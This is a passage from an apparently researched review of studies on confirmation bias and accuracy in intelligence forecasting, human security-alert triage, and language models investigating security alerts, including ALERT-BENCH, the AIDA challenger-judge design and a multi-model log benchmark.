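Dhami and other colleagues later questioned ACH's assumption that analysts look mainly at evidence that supports an explanation. They wrote problems, each with two explanations and 12 items of evidence, and labelled each item as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. They chose the labels so that someone who counted only supporting evidence would choose one explanation, while someone who also considered contradicting evidence would choose the other.

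In the first study, 161 staff and students at a British university saw the evidence in one of three layouts. Overall, 56.5% made the choice that indicates they counted only supporting evidence. Most people who read the evidence as ordinary text or as a standard ACH matrix did so. When the researchers swapped the matrix's rows and columns, giving each explanation its own row, most people took the contradictions into account (p = 0.009; φ = 0.24, a fairly small effect). The researchers suggest that people find it easier to follow one explanation at a time across a row. If so, the standard ACH layout may work against the method's purpose.

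The second study involved 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, all of whom saw the standard layout.

| Evidence counted | People | Share who responded correctly to a change in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 41 (66%) | 98% |
| Supporting only | 12 (19%) | 73% |
| Contradicting only, as ACH prescribes | 9 (15%) | 33% |

Two-thirds of the Dutch participants thus weighed both kinds of evidence and noticed when the researchers made some of it less credible. The 33% in the bottom row is three people, so it is only weak evidence that the ACH rule makes analysts less attentive to credibility.

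These participants did much better than the university sample, but experience may not be the reason. They averaged 2.3 out of 3 on a short test of resisting tempting but wrong answers, compared with 0.5 for the university sample. Intelligence services may attract or select people who are good at such problems. A study that uses students in place of analysts could therefore set the human baseline too low.

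The Dutch and MITRE results seem to conflict because the experiments measured different things. In the MITRE experiment, participants had to judge the strength of each item of evidence themselves. The bias appeared in those judgments, with experienced analysts still giving more weight to evidence for what they already believed. The Dutch participants were given the ratings and had no earlier opinion to defend. An analyst who carefully counts the evidence on both sides may still have overrated every item on one side.

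There is too little evidence to show whether intelligence analysts are more or less biased than other people. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter that pools the results of many experiments, finds no compelling evidence that these biases affect intelligence analysis differently from other kinds of analysis. It suggests that conditions such as the amount of information and reliance on memory probably matter.

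### How accurate real forecasts are

Most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). A Canadian government unit is an exception. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that the unit's 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011. One forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Experts from outside the unit judged what had happened.

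In 94% of cases the analysts were on the right side of 50%. A stricter measure is the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each forecast probability f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)².

The analysts scored 0.074, where 0 is a perfect score. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240.

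Forecasts are well calibrated when stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that events rated at 75% happen about 75% of the time. Mandel and Barnes grouped the forecasts by stated probability and averaged the squared gaps between those probabilities and the actual frequencies. This gave a calibration index of 0.016. The square root of the index gives a typical gap of about 13 percentage points. Most of the gap came from underconfidence. Making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing each 75% to 90% and each 90% to 100%, would have reduced it to less than 5 points, although Mandel and Barnes chose these changes to fit the same forecasts.

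The scores leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, because their wording was too vague to tell whether they came true. When Mandel and Barnes included these with partial marks, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. Managers and colleagues had also reviewed the forecasts before they appeared in reports. A fair comparison for a language model working alone would be the analyst's first draft, which nobody has scored.

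In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) replied that the questions might have been easy. The analysts were almost exactly right on more than half of them, and 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead. Experts had rated the questions as easier or harder only after the outcomes were known, so hindsight may have affected the ratings. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found very good calibration and underconfidence, in 2,013 forecasts. The judgements that reports highlighted as most important were as accurate as the rest. This makes it less likely that trivial questions explain the good scores, although important questions can also be easy.

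Analysts can also have a good average score despite a rare disaster, like the single missed invasion in the earlier example, so the average is very weak evidence of resistance to deception. Suppose foreign governments had deceived the Canadian analysts ten times in those years, and each time the analysts had given a 10% chance to something that then happened. Those ten errors would raise a Brier score of 0.074 only to about 0.079. Most forecasts concern events that nobody is trying to disguise, whereas a deceiver chooses the occasion and works to mislead the analysts. To measure resistance to deception, researchers would have to identify the forecasts that somebody had tried to corrupt and score them separately.

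### What happens when analysts suspect deception

The design of most of these experiments kept deception out. In the tribe experiment, the captured man had supposedly taken a truth serum, a detail Mandel and colleagues say they added so that analysts would not worry about false information. The Dutch participants read how credible each item was instead of having to work it out. Most of the evidence about the USS Iowa was reliable, and later evidence contradicted only three items.

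Whitesmith's experiment came closer to the problem of deceptive sources, since the real case for Iraqi weapons had relied on a defector's inventions. The possibility of deception or dishonesty influenced participants' judgements of credibility more than any other factor. People evidently consider deception when they evaluate a source, even without a special method. But the Cabinet Office's version of ACH left credibility out of the scores, so a participant could conclude that a source was probably lying and still give the report full weight.

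Suspecting deception can also lead analysts to keep a mistaken belief. Cheikes and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which pairs of American army intelligence analysts predicted which route an enemy would take, then received three rounds of 15 reports. In each round, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral. The analysts' confidence tended to rise, although evidence this balanced should have left it roughly unchanged. They gave less weight to reports that contradicted their first choice, and sometimes dismissed them as deliberate deception.

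None of these experiments measures how often analysts detect planted evidence. To measure this, researchers would have to mix planted reports with equally surprising genuine ones, then count both the planted reports analysts accept and the genuine reports they reject.

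## Security analysts triaging alerts

A security alert usually takes only minutes to settle, unlike most intelligence questions, so researchers can give analysts a batch of alerts with known answers and count their mistakes. These counts are the closest human equivalent of a language model's score on alert triage, but some depend heavily on how many of the alerts come from real attacks.

### Why most alerts are harmless

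Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Nearly half of those surveyed received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some in large organisations received more than 100,000 and had fewer than 20 analysts to deal with them. One respondent said that 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

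The 99% in the title is an interviewee's estimate, not a count. When the researchers asked what people meant by a false positive, they found that most of the false positives were what analysts call benign triggers, alarms that the software raises as designed but that have a legitimate cause. One company set off an alarm whenever it sold a "drop table", apparently a kind of folding side table, because attackers use the same words as a command to delete data from a database.

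Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a working SOC's network alerts in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. They attributed most alarms to benign triggers, such as a vulnerability scan the company itself scheduled, according to Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*. The title of the Yang study also names a middle group, attack attempts, which are hostile but which many SOCs want their first-line analysts to close if they failed. An analyst can therefore understand an alert correctly and still give the wrong answer under a particular SOC's rules.

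To recognise a benign trigger, an analyst has to know what is normal for the company. One interviewee told Alahmadi and colleagues about a flood of unusual network traffic that nobody, including the networking team at the next desks, could explain. It came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling them. Analysts who work for an outside contractor may know even less, because some customers won't share their network diagrams.

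Analysts also have incentives to report alerts or to close them. Analysts who work for contractors tend to report anything suspicious, since a missed attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. But some SOCs judge analysts by how many alerts they close. Escalating an alert does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. In 2013, new software at the American retailer Target detected the malware attackers were using to steal customers' card details. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alert to the company's SOC in Minneapolis, which ignored it.

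### An experiment with more and fewer false alarms

Security researchers had long argued that frequent false alarms make analysts worse at their work. Layman and Roden (2023) tested this in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, with 52 volunteers recruited through two computer security courses, e-mail lists and the security office at an American university. Few of them were therefore likely to be working analysts.

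The volunteers played junior analysts handling alarms for "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. An alarm might show logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Each alarm also gave the number of failed logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user had a virtual private network, which can make someone appear to be in another city. A written guide explained how to weigh these clues.

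Each participant judged 50 scored alarms and two attention-check alarms. One participant failed the attention check and was excluded, leaving 51. Of the scored alarms, 25 were real for a randomly assigned group of 25 participants and 7 were real for the other 26, so the false-alarm rates were 50% and 86%. Participants didn't know these proportions or learn whether their answers were right.

| Mean (median in brackets) | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
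|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 78% (83%) | 69% (86%) |
| Precision | 80% (80%) | 42% (33%) |
| Correct verdicts | 75% (74%) | 76% (76%) |
| Minutes taken | 14.0 (13.4) | 19.3 (18.8) |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the difference in sensitivity was not (p = 0.098). The abstract gives median precision as 47% lower in the second group, but the gap was 47 percentage points, or nearly 60% in relative terms.

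Layman and Roden conclude that software with a false-alarm rate of "only" 50% would make analysts significantly more accurate. But the two groups gave almost the same share of correct verdicts, and simple arithmetic accounts for the fall in precision. In the first group half the alarms were real, so the share of correct verdicts lies midway between sensitivity and specificity. If 75% of verdicts were correct and sensitivity was 78%, specificity must have been about 72%. Now suppose that these people had judged the second group's alarms exactly as well:

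- Real alarms escalated: 0.78 × 7 ≈ 5.5
- False alarms escalated: 0.28 × 43 ≈ 12.0
- Precision: 5.5 / (5.5 + 12.0) ≈ 31%

The second group's median precision was 33% and its mean was 42%, so it did at least as well as this calculation predicts. Nearly all of the fall in precision could have happened without anyone becoming less skilled. The same method gives the second group a specificity of about 77%, slightly better than the first group's. Its members escalated more false alarms, about 10 each against 7, but only because they saw more of them. The calculated figures are approximate because they rely on group averages, and the average of individuals' precision can differ from the precision of the whole group.

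The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

With sensitivity fixed at 78% and specificity at 72%, it gives:

| Share of alerts that are real attacks | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 74% |
| 25% | 48% |
| 14% | 31% |
| 1% | 3% |

The 25% and 1% rows match what the two survey respondents said about their own alerts. Two equally skilled analysts in those workplaces would have very different precision, and the analyst in the 1% row would escalate about 36 harmless alerts for every real attack. Specificity would have to rise from 72% to 99.2% for half of that analyst's escalations to be correct.

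The extra time is harder to explain. People in the second group spent about 21 seconds on each alarm, compared with 16 in the first. The mix of alarms could explain this too, but only if false alarms took about 24 seconds and real ones about 8. Layman and Roden suggest instead that people who rarely see a real alarm are slower to learn what one looks like. They did not compare the time people spent on real and false alarms, which would have helped decide between these explanations.

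### Whether people miss rare attacks

Sensitivity, unlike precision, does not fall automatically when attacks become rarer, so a fall means that people are treating the attacks themselves differently. In the experiment by Layman and Roden, average sensitivity was 9 percentage points lower in the group with fewer real alarms, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 3. The estimate is imprecise because each person in that group saw only seven real alarms, so missing one lowered their sensitivity by 14 points.

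Sawyer and Hancock (2018) did find such an effect, in an experiment on malicious e-mails that Layman and Roden summarise. People became worse at detecting the malicious messages, but only when 99% of messages were harmless. The two results are compatible, since real alarms were still fairly common at 14%. The share of real alarms in a working analyst's queue may be much closer to 1%.

People might miss rare attacks because they get too little practice at spotting them. Dutt and colleagues (2012) trained one group on a set of alarms that was 52% threats and another on a set that was 12% threats. Both groups then judged a set that was 32% threats. The group trained with more threats caught more of them and mistook fewer harmless alarms for threats, so it had become better at telling the two apart.

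An analyst may also demand stronger evidence because they have learned that attacks are rare, and this can be reasonable. Suppose the clues in an alert are 20 times as likely in an attack as in legitimate activity. If half of all alerts are attacks, the chance that this one is an attack is 95%. If 1% are, it is only 17%. Even at 17%, closing the alert would be a mistake if a missed attack does more than about five times as much harm as a needless escalation, and it usually does far more than that.

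Triage experiments nearly always contain a much higher proportion of attacks than a real queue, because otherwise researchers would need thousands of alerts to observe a few misses. If people miss a larger share of attacks when attacks are rare, analysts' sensitivity at work is lower than the experiments suggest.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

In April 2025 Moosmann and colleagues tested 12 full-time analysts on six cases from the analysts' own SOC in German-speaking Europe. The cases were several weeks old. The analysts had 30 minutes for all six and could use their usual tools, except AI. For each case they had to decide whether the alarm was genuine and explain why in their own words.

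| Case | Right verdicts (of 12) | Right reasons (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own vulnerability scan (harmless) | 12 | 8 |
| Software developers' traffic (harmless) | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server (attack) | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connection checks (scored as harmless) | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated messages on an unstable Wi-Fi link (harmless) | 9 | 3 |
| Quarantined malicious script (attack) | 10 | 4 |

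The analysts gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%. If the decisions were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 73% to 90%. The 12 failures include three cases that analysts skipped, so 87% of the verdicts they gave were right. They recognised the two attacks in 19 of 24 decisions (79%). Calling all six cases harmless would have been right 67% of the time.

The researchers scored the Windows case as harmless, but they call it a true alarm in a footnote because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the case was an attack, the share of correct verdicts falls to 54 of 72, or 75%.

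The paper counts 22 correct explanations and reports them as 31% of all 72 decisions, 37% of the 60 right verdicts, and 39% of the 57 right verdicts that came with an explanation. The results for individual analysts add up to 23, which would raise each percentage by one or two points. By any of these measures, analysts who reached the right verdict usually failed to give the right reason.

Eleven analysts correctly dismissed the developers' traffic, but only one could explain it. Some confirmed that they had judged it by whether the activity felt normal. For the attacks, some analysts repeated the name of the alert or wrote that the security software had called the file malicious, which would be equally true of a false alarm. The analysts who did best compared several sources and looked for related activity. Those who did worst tended to rely on a single detail, and one finished in 18 minutes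 and was very confident. Many complained that information was missing when nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's list of machines.

These results probably understate what the analysts knew. They had about five minutes per case, and most said this was too short. The researchers rejected vague explanations as well as false ones. They acknowledge that some analysts may have understood a case but described it badly. Three people judged the explanations and initially agreed on 82% of them. Even so, it is worrying if analysts dismiss alerts because they look familiar, since an attacker could imitate the developers' usual traffic. An analyst who never knew why that traffic was harmless would have no way to notice the difference.

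### Giving analysts a fixed procedure

Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology tried to make junior analysts' investigations more thorough. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, worked with senior staff at a commercial SOC to write a procedure with 13 steps in four stages:

1. Check whether the alert is relevant, including how specific and how old the detection rule is.
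2. Look for other alerts, both earlier ones of the same type and those from the same machines at about the same time.
3. Examine the context, such as the traffic, the purpose of the targeted machine and its behaviour afterwards.
4. Look for evidence of an attack, including who was behind it and whether it succeeded.

The procedure lists what analysts should look at but leaves the verdict to them. Ten analysts, all interns from a master's programme in security, judged 80 alerts each. Most of the alerts came from a real network, and the researchers added ten attacks by replaying recorded malicious traffic. They scored only the 50 alerts for which a senior analyst had set the answers, and each group of five analysts gave 100 scored verdicts.

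| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts escalated | 39 of 44 (89%) | 29 of 44 (66%) |
| Harmless alerts closed | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |
| All correct verdicts | 92 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

Analysts who followed the procedure were correct 92% of the time, against 82% for those who didn't, which is only about an eighth higher. The abstract's figure of "2.5 times more likely to be accurate" is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The improvement in sensitivity is more impressive, because the analysts caught many more attacks without escalating more of the harmless alerts in the scored set.

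This result warrants caution, though. Kersten and colleagues did not assign the analysts at random. The first five recruits learned the procedure and the next five did not, so the first group may have been better analysts or benefited from the extra training. The senior analyst who set the correct answers had also helped write the procedure, so following it may have taught the juniors to agree with that analyst. Three people in the second group made 12 of its 15 misses. Comparing the ten analysts' individual scores, instead of treating the verdicts as independent, gives a 95% interval of about zero to 50 points for the gain in sensitivity.

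The team then built the procedure into the SOC's software, as Kersten, Darré and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts*. Four working analysts used it on ten alerts each and gave 36 correct verdicts out of 40. They missed 3 of 20 attack alerts, one because the attacker's server had shut down before the experiment. The only false alarm came from an analyst who correctly saw that an attack had failed but escalated it anyway. The analysts spent a median of 16.5 minutes on attack alerts and 7 on harmless ones. Explaining the extra time in the impossible-travel experiment would require the opposite pattern, although the tasks were very different.

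A second test compared students with and without the tool. Of the 57 who took part, 54 completed the forms in the right order. The table shows the share who reached the correct verdict.

| Alert | With the tool (24 students) | Without it (30 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed scan (harmless) | 88% | 77% |
| Malware contacting its controller (attack) | 67% | 83% |
| Suspicious web requests (harmless) | 63% | 37% |

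None of these differences is statistically significant, and the researchers estimated that they would have needed about 180 students to reliably detect the difference for the real attack. But students with the tool were more likely to close each alert, including the real attack, so the tool may have made them more willing to dismiss alerts without making them better at telling attacks from harmless activity.

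Five of the eight students who missed the attack while using the tool had noticed that the attacker connected successfully, compared with one of the five who missed it without the tool. The five tool users knew a key fact and still gave the wrong verdict, whereas many of the analysts tested by Moosmann and colleagues gave the right verdict without knowing the key facts. The students may not have understood what the SOC wanted them to escalate.

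### What junior analysts look at

In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) asked five junior analysts to think aloud during 400 investigations, and a record of this kind can show where an analyst stops looking. The alerts and the division of work match those of the 2023 experiment, so these may be the same sessions that the five analysts in that experiment completed without the procedure. Counting the two papers as independent evidence would be unwise.

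| Information considered | Attack alerts (44 investigations) | Harmless alerts (356 investigations) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the alert | 80% | 49% |
| Other alerts | 50% | 48% |
| Context | 98% | 97% |
| Evidence of an attack | 89% | 54% |

The analysts took a median of eight steps to investigate an attack alert and four for a harmless one. Stopping earlier is sensible if the first few steps show that an alert is harmless. In 24 investigations, for example, an analyst dismissed a harmless alert because the server had replied with "404", meaning that the requested page did not exist.

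The analysts were less careful about an alert's history. They often remarked from memory that an alert was common, but an analyst searched the records only once to find out how often one had occurred before. The supporting software changed this. Four analysts who used it in 36 later investigations looked at other alerts, including the history of the same alert, 89% of the time. They also needed fewer steps for attack alerts, with a median of 5.5. Kersten and colleagues did not report whether these analysts reached more accurate verdicts.

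### Expecting a false alarm

The clearest example of expectation leading to an error comes from the 2023 experiment and involves JA3 alerts, which identify a program by how it sets up an encrypted connection. Harmless programs and malware can have the same JA3 fingerprint, so these alerts are often false. Two analysts without the procedure had seen many such false alarms and dismissed a JA3 alert that came from an attack, despite evidence that the machine had connected to a suspicious address. Analysts who followed the procedure found a related alert and escalated it. One of them said, "It's weird. JA3 is never interesting for us."

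The expectation was reasonable, because if nearly all alerts of one type are false, the next one probably is too, and an analyst with thousands of alerts to read has to take that into account. But under Thompson's test, an alert type's poor record is irrelevant to interpreting the logs, because it does not change what they would contain if there were an attack. The record becomes a source of confirmation bias if it leads the analyst to explain away a suspicious connection, or to stop before looking for one.

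Kersten and colleagues describe this as an example and did not measure how often it happens. No other study described here directly measures confirmation bias in security analysts either. The studies by Layman and Roden and by Moosmann and colleagues counted errors, as did the Eindhoven experiments on the procedure and the tool. None of them compared verdicts on the same alerts between analysts who had been given a reason to expect a particular answer and analysts who had not. Alahmadi and colleagues collected analysts' opinions about their work.

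The think-aloud study came closest to measuring confirmation bias, because it recorded what analysts searched for. But the researchers classified each search by the type of information sought, not by whether the result could have counted against the analyst's current belief. One analyst started on a scan alert by checking whether the targeted machine had replied, apparently hoping that it had not, so that the alert could be dismissed quickly. This looks like a search for confirmation, but it was also a good test, because a reply would have been a reason to keep investigating.

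Layman and Roden cite several experiments on other kinds of alarm that manipulated expectations directly. People were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and they obeyed it at about the rate they had been told. This is a poor strategy when they have nothing else to go on. If an alarm is right 75% of the time, someone who always obeys it will be right 75% of the time, while someone who obeys it at random on 75% of occasions will be right only 62.5% of the time. The experiments show that people adjust to an alarm's stated accuracy. Because that accuracy was useful information, the experiments do not show how far an irrelevant or false hint would sway a security analyst.

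## Language models investigating alerts and incidents

A language model with search tools leaves a complete transcript of what it looked for, which human analysts rarely do. In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues used such transcripts to study 6,235 investigations by GPT-4.1. The model missed at least 40% of attacks under each of the five usual ways of organising its work, but only 3% under a redesigned procedure. The transcripts help researchers separate confirmation bias from other causes of these errors.

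### The ALERT-BENCH test

To build their test, ALERT-BENCH, the researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a system that stores security records and raises alerts. They sampled 1,247 of the alerts, 225 of which came from the attack, and gave them one at a time to GPT-4.1 to investigate with search tools. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, 18 months before the study appeared.

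The table compares the five methods. Some of the counts are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | How it works | Attacks missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Decides, then criticises and revises its verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
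| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Decides, then asks and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest method missed the fewest attacks, although Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert. All five methods missed the same 26 attacks and caught the same 32. They disagreed on the other 167, because of differences between the methods or chance. Each method ran only once per alert, so it is unclear how many verdicts would have changed if the same method had run again.

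The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so the miss rates mainly measure how well GPT-4.1 recognised an attacker probing a web server. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have missed only five attacks and raised no false alarms. GPT-4.1 did not have this information, and in many companies harmless activity causes such errors too.

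### Searches that found nothing

GPT-4.1 was much more likely to dismiss an attack if its searches returned no records. The table shows how many attack alerts it dismissed under three of the methods.

| | No records found | Some records found |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 44 of 55 (80%) | 47 of 170 (28%) |
| ReAct | 69 of 70 (99%) | 47 of 155 (30%) |
| Self-Refine | 50 of 52 (96%) | 65 of 173 (38%) |

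ReAct missed 25 more attacks than Direct-Prompt, and the whole difference came from investigations that found nothing.

An empty search is good evidence only if it would probably have found something that was there, as with the weapons inspections in Iraq. The model's searches did not meet that condition. Across the five methods, it closed 1,148 alerts without having found any records, and 211 of them (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so these alerts were about as likely to be attacks as alerts picked at random. The model gave empty searches too much weight, the opposite of the American analysts' mistake.

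This resembles confirmation bias in an analyst who expects a false alarm and takes the absence of contrary evidence as support. But the model may have had no initial bias toward a false alarm and may instead have overestimated how much a narrow search can rule out. The alerts that led to empty searches may also have been harder to judge for other reasons, since nobody assigned the empty results at random.

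Tsegai and colleagues use the harmless alerts as a control. The share of these that the model dismissed differed by at most 2.8 percentage points depending on whether it found records. This is weak reassurance, because the model dismissed nearly all harmless alerts anyway, and an empty search could hardly make it dismiss more. Empty searches also can't explain most of the errors, since the model had found at least some records in 391 of the 602 missed attacks.

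To show confirmation bias, an experimenter has to control what the model believes at the start. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) does this by giving some search agents a wrong initial hypothesis and others none. In one illustration, an agent from each group opens the evidence against the hypothesis, but they give different answers. That would be bias in interpreting evidence, which Jhaveri and colleagues distinguish from the bias in selecting evidence that their number puzzle measures. A model that investigates alerts could have either bias.

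### Reviews that undid correct verdicts

Two of the methods made GPT-4.1 review its own verdicts. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The reviews look better when the corrections are expressed as a share of the verdicts that were wrong at first, and the new errors as a share of those that were right.

| | Wrong verdicts repaired | Right verdicts broken |
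|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 of 117 (14%) | 79 of 1,130 (7%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | 25 of 120 (21%) | 132 of 1,127 (12%) |

Both reviews were about twice as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one, so they had some ability to detect errors. They still did more harm than good because right verdicts outnumbered wrong ones by more than nine to one. At these rates, a review would help only if more than about a third of the first verdicts were wrong.

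Confirmation bias explains this result poorly, because it would make a model defend its first verdict, as the FBI examiners in the Mayfield case did even after the Spanish police disagreed. GPT-4.1 instead abandoned many correct verdicts, and 74 of its 95 changes under Self-Refine came without any new records. A model told to criticise its work may find fault whether or not there is any. The Self-Refine results fit this explanation fairly well, because 73 of the changes turned a dismissal into an escalation. Chain-of-Verification changed verdicts almost equally in both directions, which looks more like random instability. A useful control would be to ask the model for its verdict again without asking for criticism.

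### Closing alerts without a fuller investigation

GPT-4.1 made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, but under four of the five methods it found fewer records before a dismissal. With ReAct, for example, an average of 0.92 searches returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Dismissals should ideally follow the more thorough investigation, because a wrong dismissal is the worse error.

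In Kersten and colleagues' think-aloud study, junior analysts also took fewer steps on harmless alerts than on attacks. But stopping early is hard to justify if the first few steps revealed nothing. Even then, the number of searches doesn't show whether the model avoided evidence that could have contradicted it.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of models diagnosing faults in cloud computing, uses a more direct measure. It records premature commitment when a model could have explored but went straight to a definite cause after listing fewer than two reasonable alternatives. In ALERT-BENCH transcripts, this rule could distinguish a model that never considered an attack from one that considered it but searched badly. It would still miss alternatives that a model considered but didn't write down.

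### Adding a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA, in which GPT-4.1 plays three separate roles:

1. The Strategist chooses up to five searches, then commits to a verdict and cites evidence for it.
2. The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps.
3. The Judge decides, or asks for another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds. To close an alert, it needs positive evidence of a harmless cause or a sufficiently complete investigation.

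AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%) and escalated 12 harmless alerts. It sent 18.4% of alerts to human analysts, compared with 10.8% for Direct-Prompt, but 84 of the 95 additional alerts were real attacks. False alarms would make up a larger share of escalations where attacks are rarer. If only 1% of alerts were attacks, about 45% of AIDA's escalations would be genuine at the same error rates. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, while Direct-Prompt cost less than 2.

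The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, and every time it removed a false alarm. Neither the Adversary nor the Judge caught an attack that the Strategist had dismissed, so they don't explain the increase in attacks found. The researchers also removed roles one at a time, on a subset of 300 alerts.

| Roles | Attacks missed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
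| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system, at less than a fifth of the length in tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The differences between these rows are small, but all four configurations did far better than the original methods.

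The Strategist's instructions are a likely reason for the improvement. In them, the researchers tell the Strategist that missing an attack is much worse than escalating a harmless alert, and that an empty search does not show that an alert is harmless. They also tell it that the text of the alert may be the only sign of a scan, which is particularly helpful in a sample that is largely scans. The researchers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. Giving Direct-Prompt the same instructions would show how much of the improvement they explain.

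AIDA also ran searches that returned nothing in only 10 of its 225 attack investigations, compared with between 97 and 208 for the older methods. It missed the attack in four of those 10.

AIDA's ability to handle other attacks is less clear. It caught only one of the five attack alerts that did not come from web probing. On a second recording with a wider range of attacks, it caught 19 of 20 and raised two false alarms. In the one case it missed, AIDA first searched for a web address that appeared only once in a larger scan. The search returned only the original alert, and all three roles agreed to close it.

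The Adversary and the Judge receive the Strategist's verdict before they begin, just as the second FBI examiner knew the first examiner's match. They also cannot run their own searches, so they are likely to miss whatever the Strategist missed. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tests whether confirmation bias persists in judge models that can gather their own evidence. In alert triage, giving a second investigator only the alert would be closer to blind verification.

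AIDA's results also depend on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model from the first half of 2026, made the same numbers of errors as GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts. Gemma 4 31B, also from the first half of 2026, caught all 54 attacks but escalated 31 harmless alerts. GPT-OSS 120B, from August 2025, missed 21 attacks. Of two Llama 3.1 models from July 2024, the larger missed 13 attacks and the smaller missed 49.

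### False alarms shared by several models

GPT-4.1 dismissed alerts too readily, but other models have made the opposite error. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models computer logs from 51 scenarios. The models had no search tools and read the logs in extracts, usually of 400 lines. Their tasks included triage, finding stolen data and identifying ways an attacker could regain access. The table combines the two sets of triage scenarios.

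| Model | Released | Attack scenarios caught (of 10) | Harmless extracts flagged (of 166) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 7 | 12 (7%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10 | 15 (9%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 10 | 24 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | First half of 2025 | 10 | 133 (80%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | First half of 2025 | 10 | 134 (81%) |

The scoring rule inflates the scores of models that flag many extracts. An attack scenario counts as caught if the model flags any extract from it, even one unrelated to the attack. A model that flagged 80% of all extracts at random would be credited with catching a five-extract scenario more than 99.9% of the time. The perfect scores of the two Gemini models are therefore almost no evidence that they can recognise attacks.

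Most false alarms, 350 across all the tasks, were each raised by only one or two models. Four or more models agreed on 19. Anand and colleagues read the models' explanations for these 19 and found that in 18 cases they relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks, and in 17 they also emphasised the sequence of events.

In one case, the computer had run scripts called "invis.vbs" and "login_keys_64bit.bat", and GPT-5 mini concluded from the names that somebody was stealing passwords or recording keystrokes. In another, a scheduled task called "clear_logs" ran a file called "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat". Gemini 2.5 Pro described the task as the "most damning evidence", and GPT-5 also relied on the file's name. The dataset's creators had labelled all this activity harmless. Anand and colleagues thought four of the 19 cases were hard to label without knowing more about the organisation,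 including one in which somebody had turned off system integrity checks.

A suspicious name is relevant under Thompson's test, because attackers may use such names more often than administrators do. But it is weak evidence, since administrators also name scripts after what the scripts do, and a careful attacker would pick a dull name. The models seem to have given the names too much weight, much as some of the analysts in the previous section explained an attack by repeating the name of the alert.

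However, the explanations may not reflect what caused the verdicts. File names might appear just as often in explanations of attacks that the models correctly identified. Renaming the files and running the models again would directly test whether the names affected the verdicts.

Combining models improves accuracy less when the models share errors. A majority vote among these five would have removed the 350 false alarms that only one or two raised, but none of the 19. Many of the individual errors were also unstable. When the researchers presented the same events in two log formats, only 1 of 75 false alarms appeared in both.

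### Alerts supplied with their evidence

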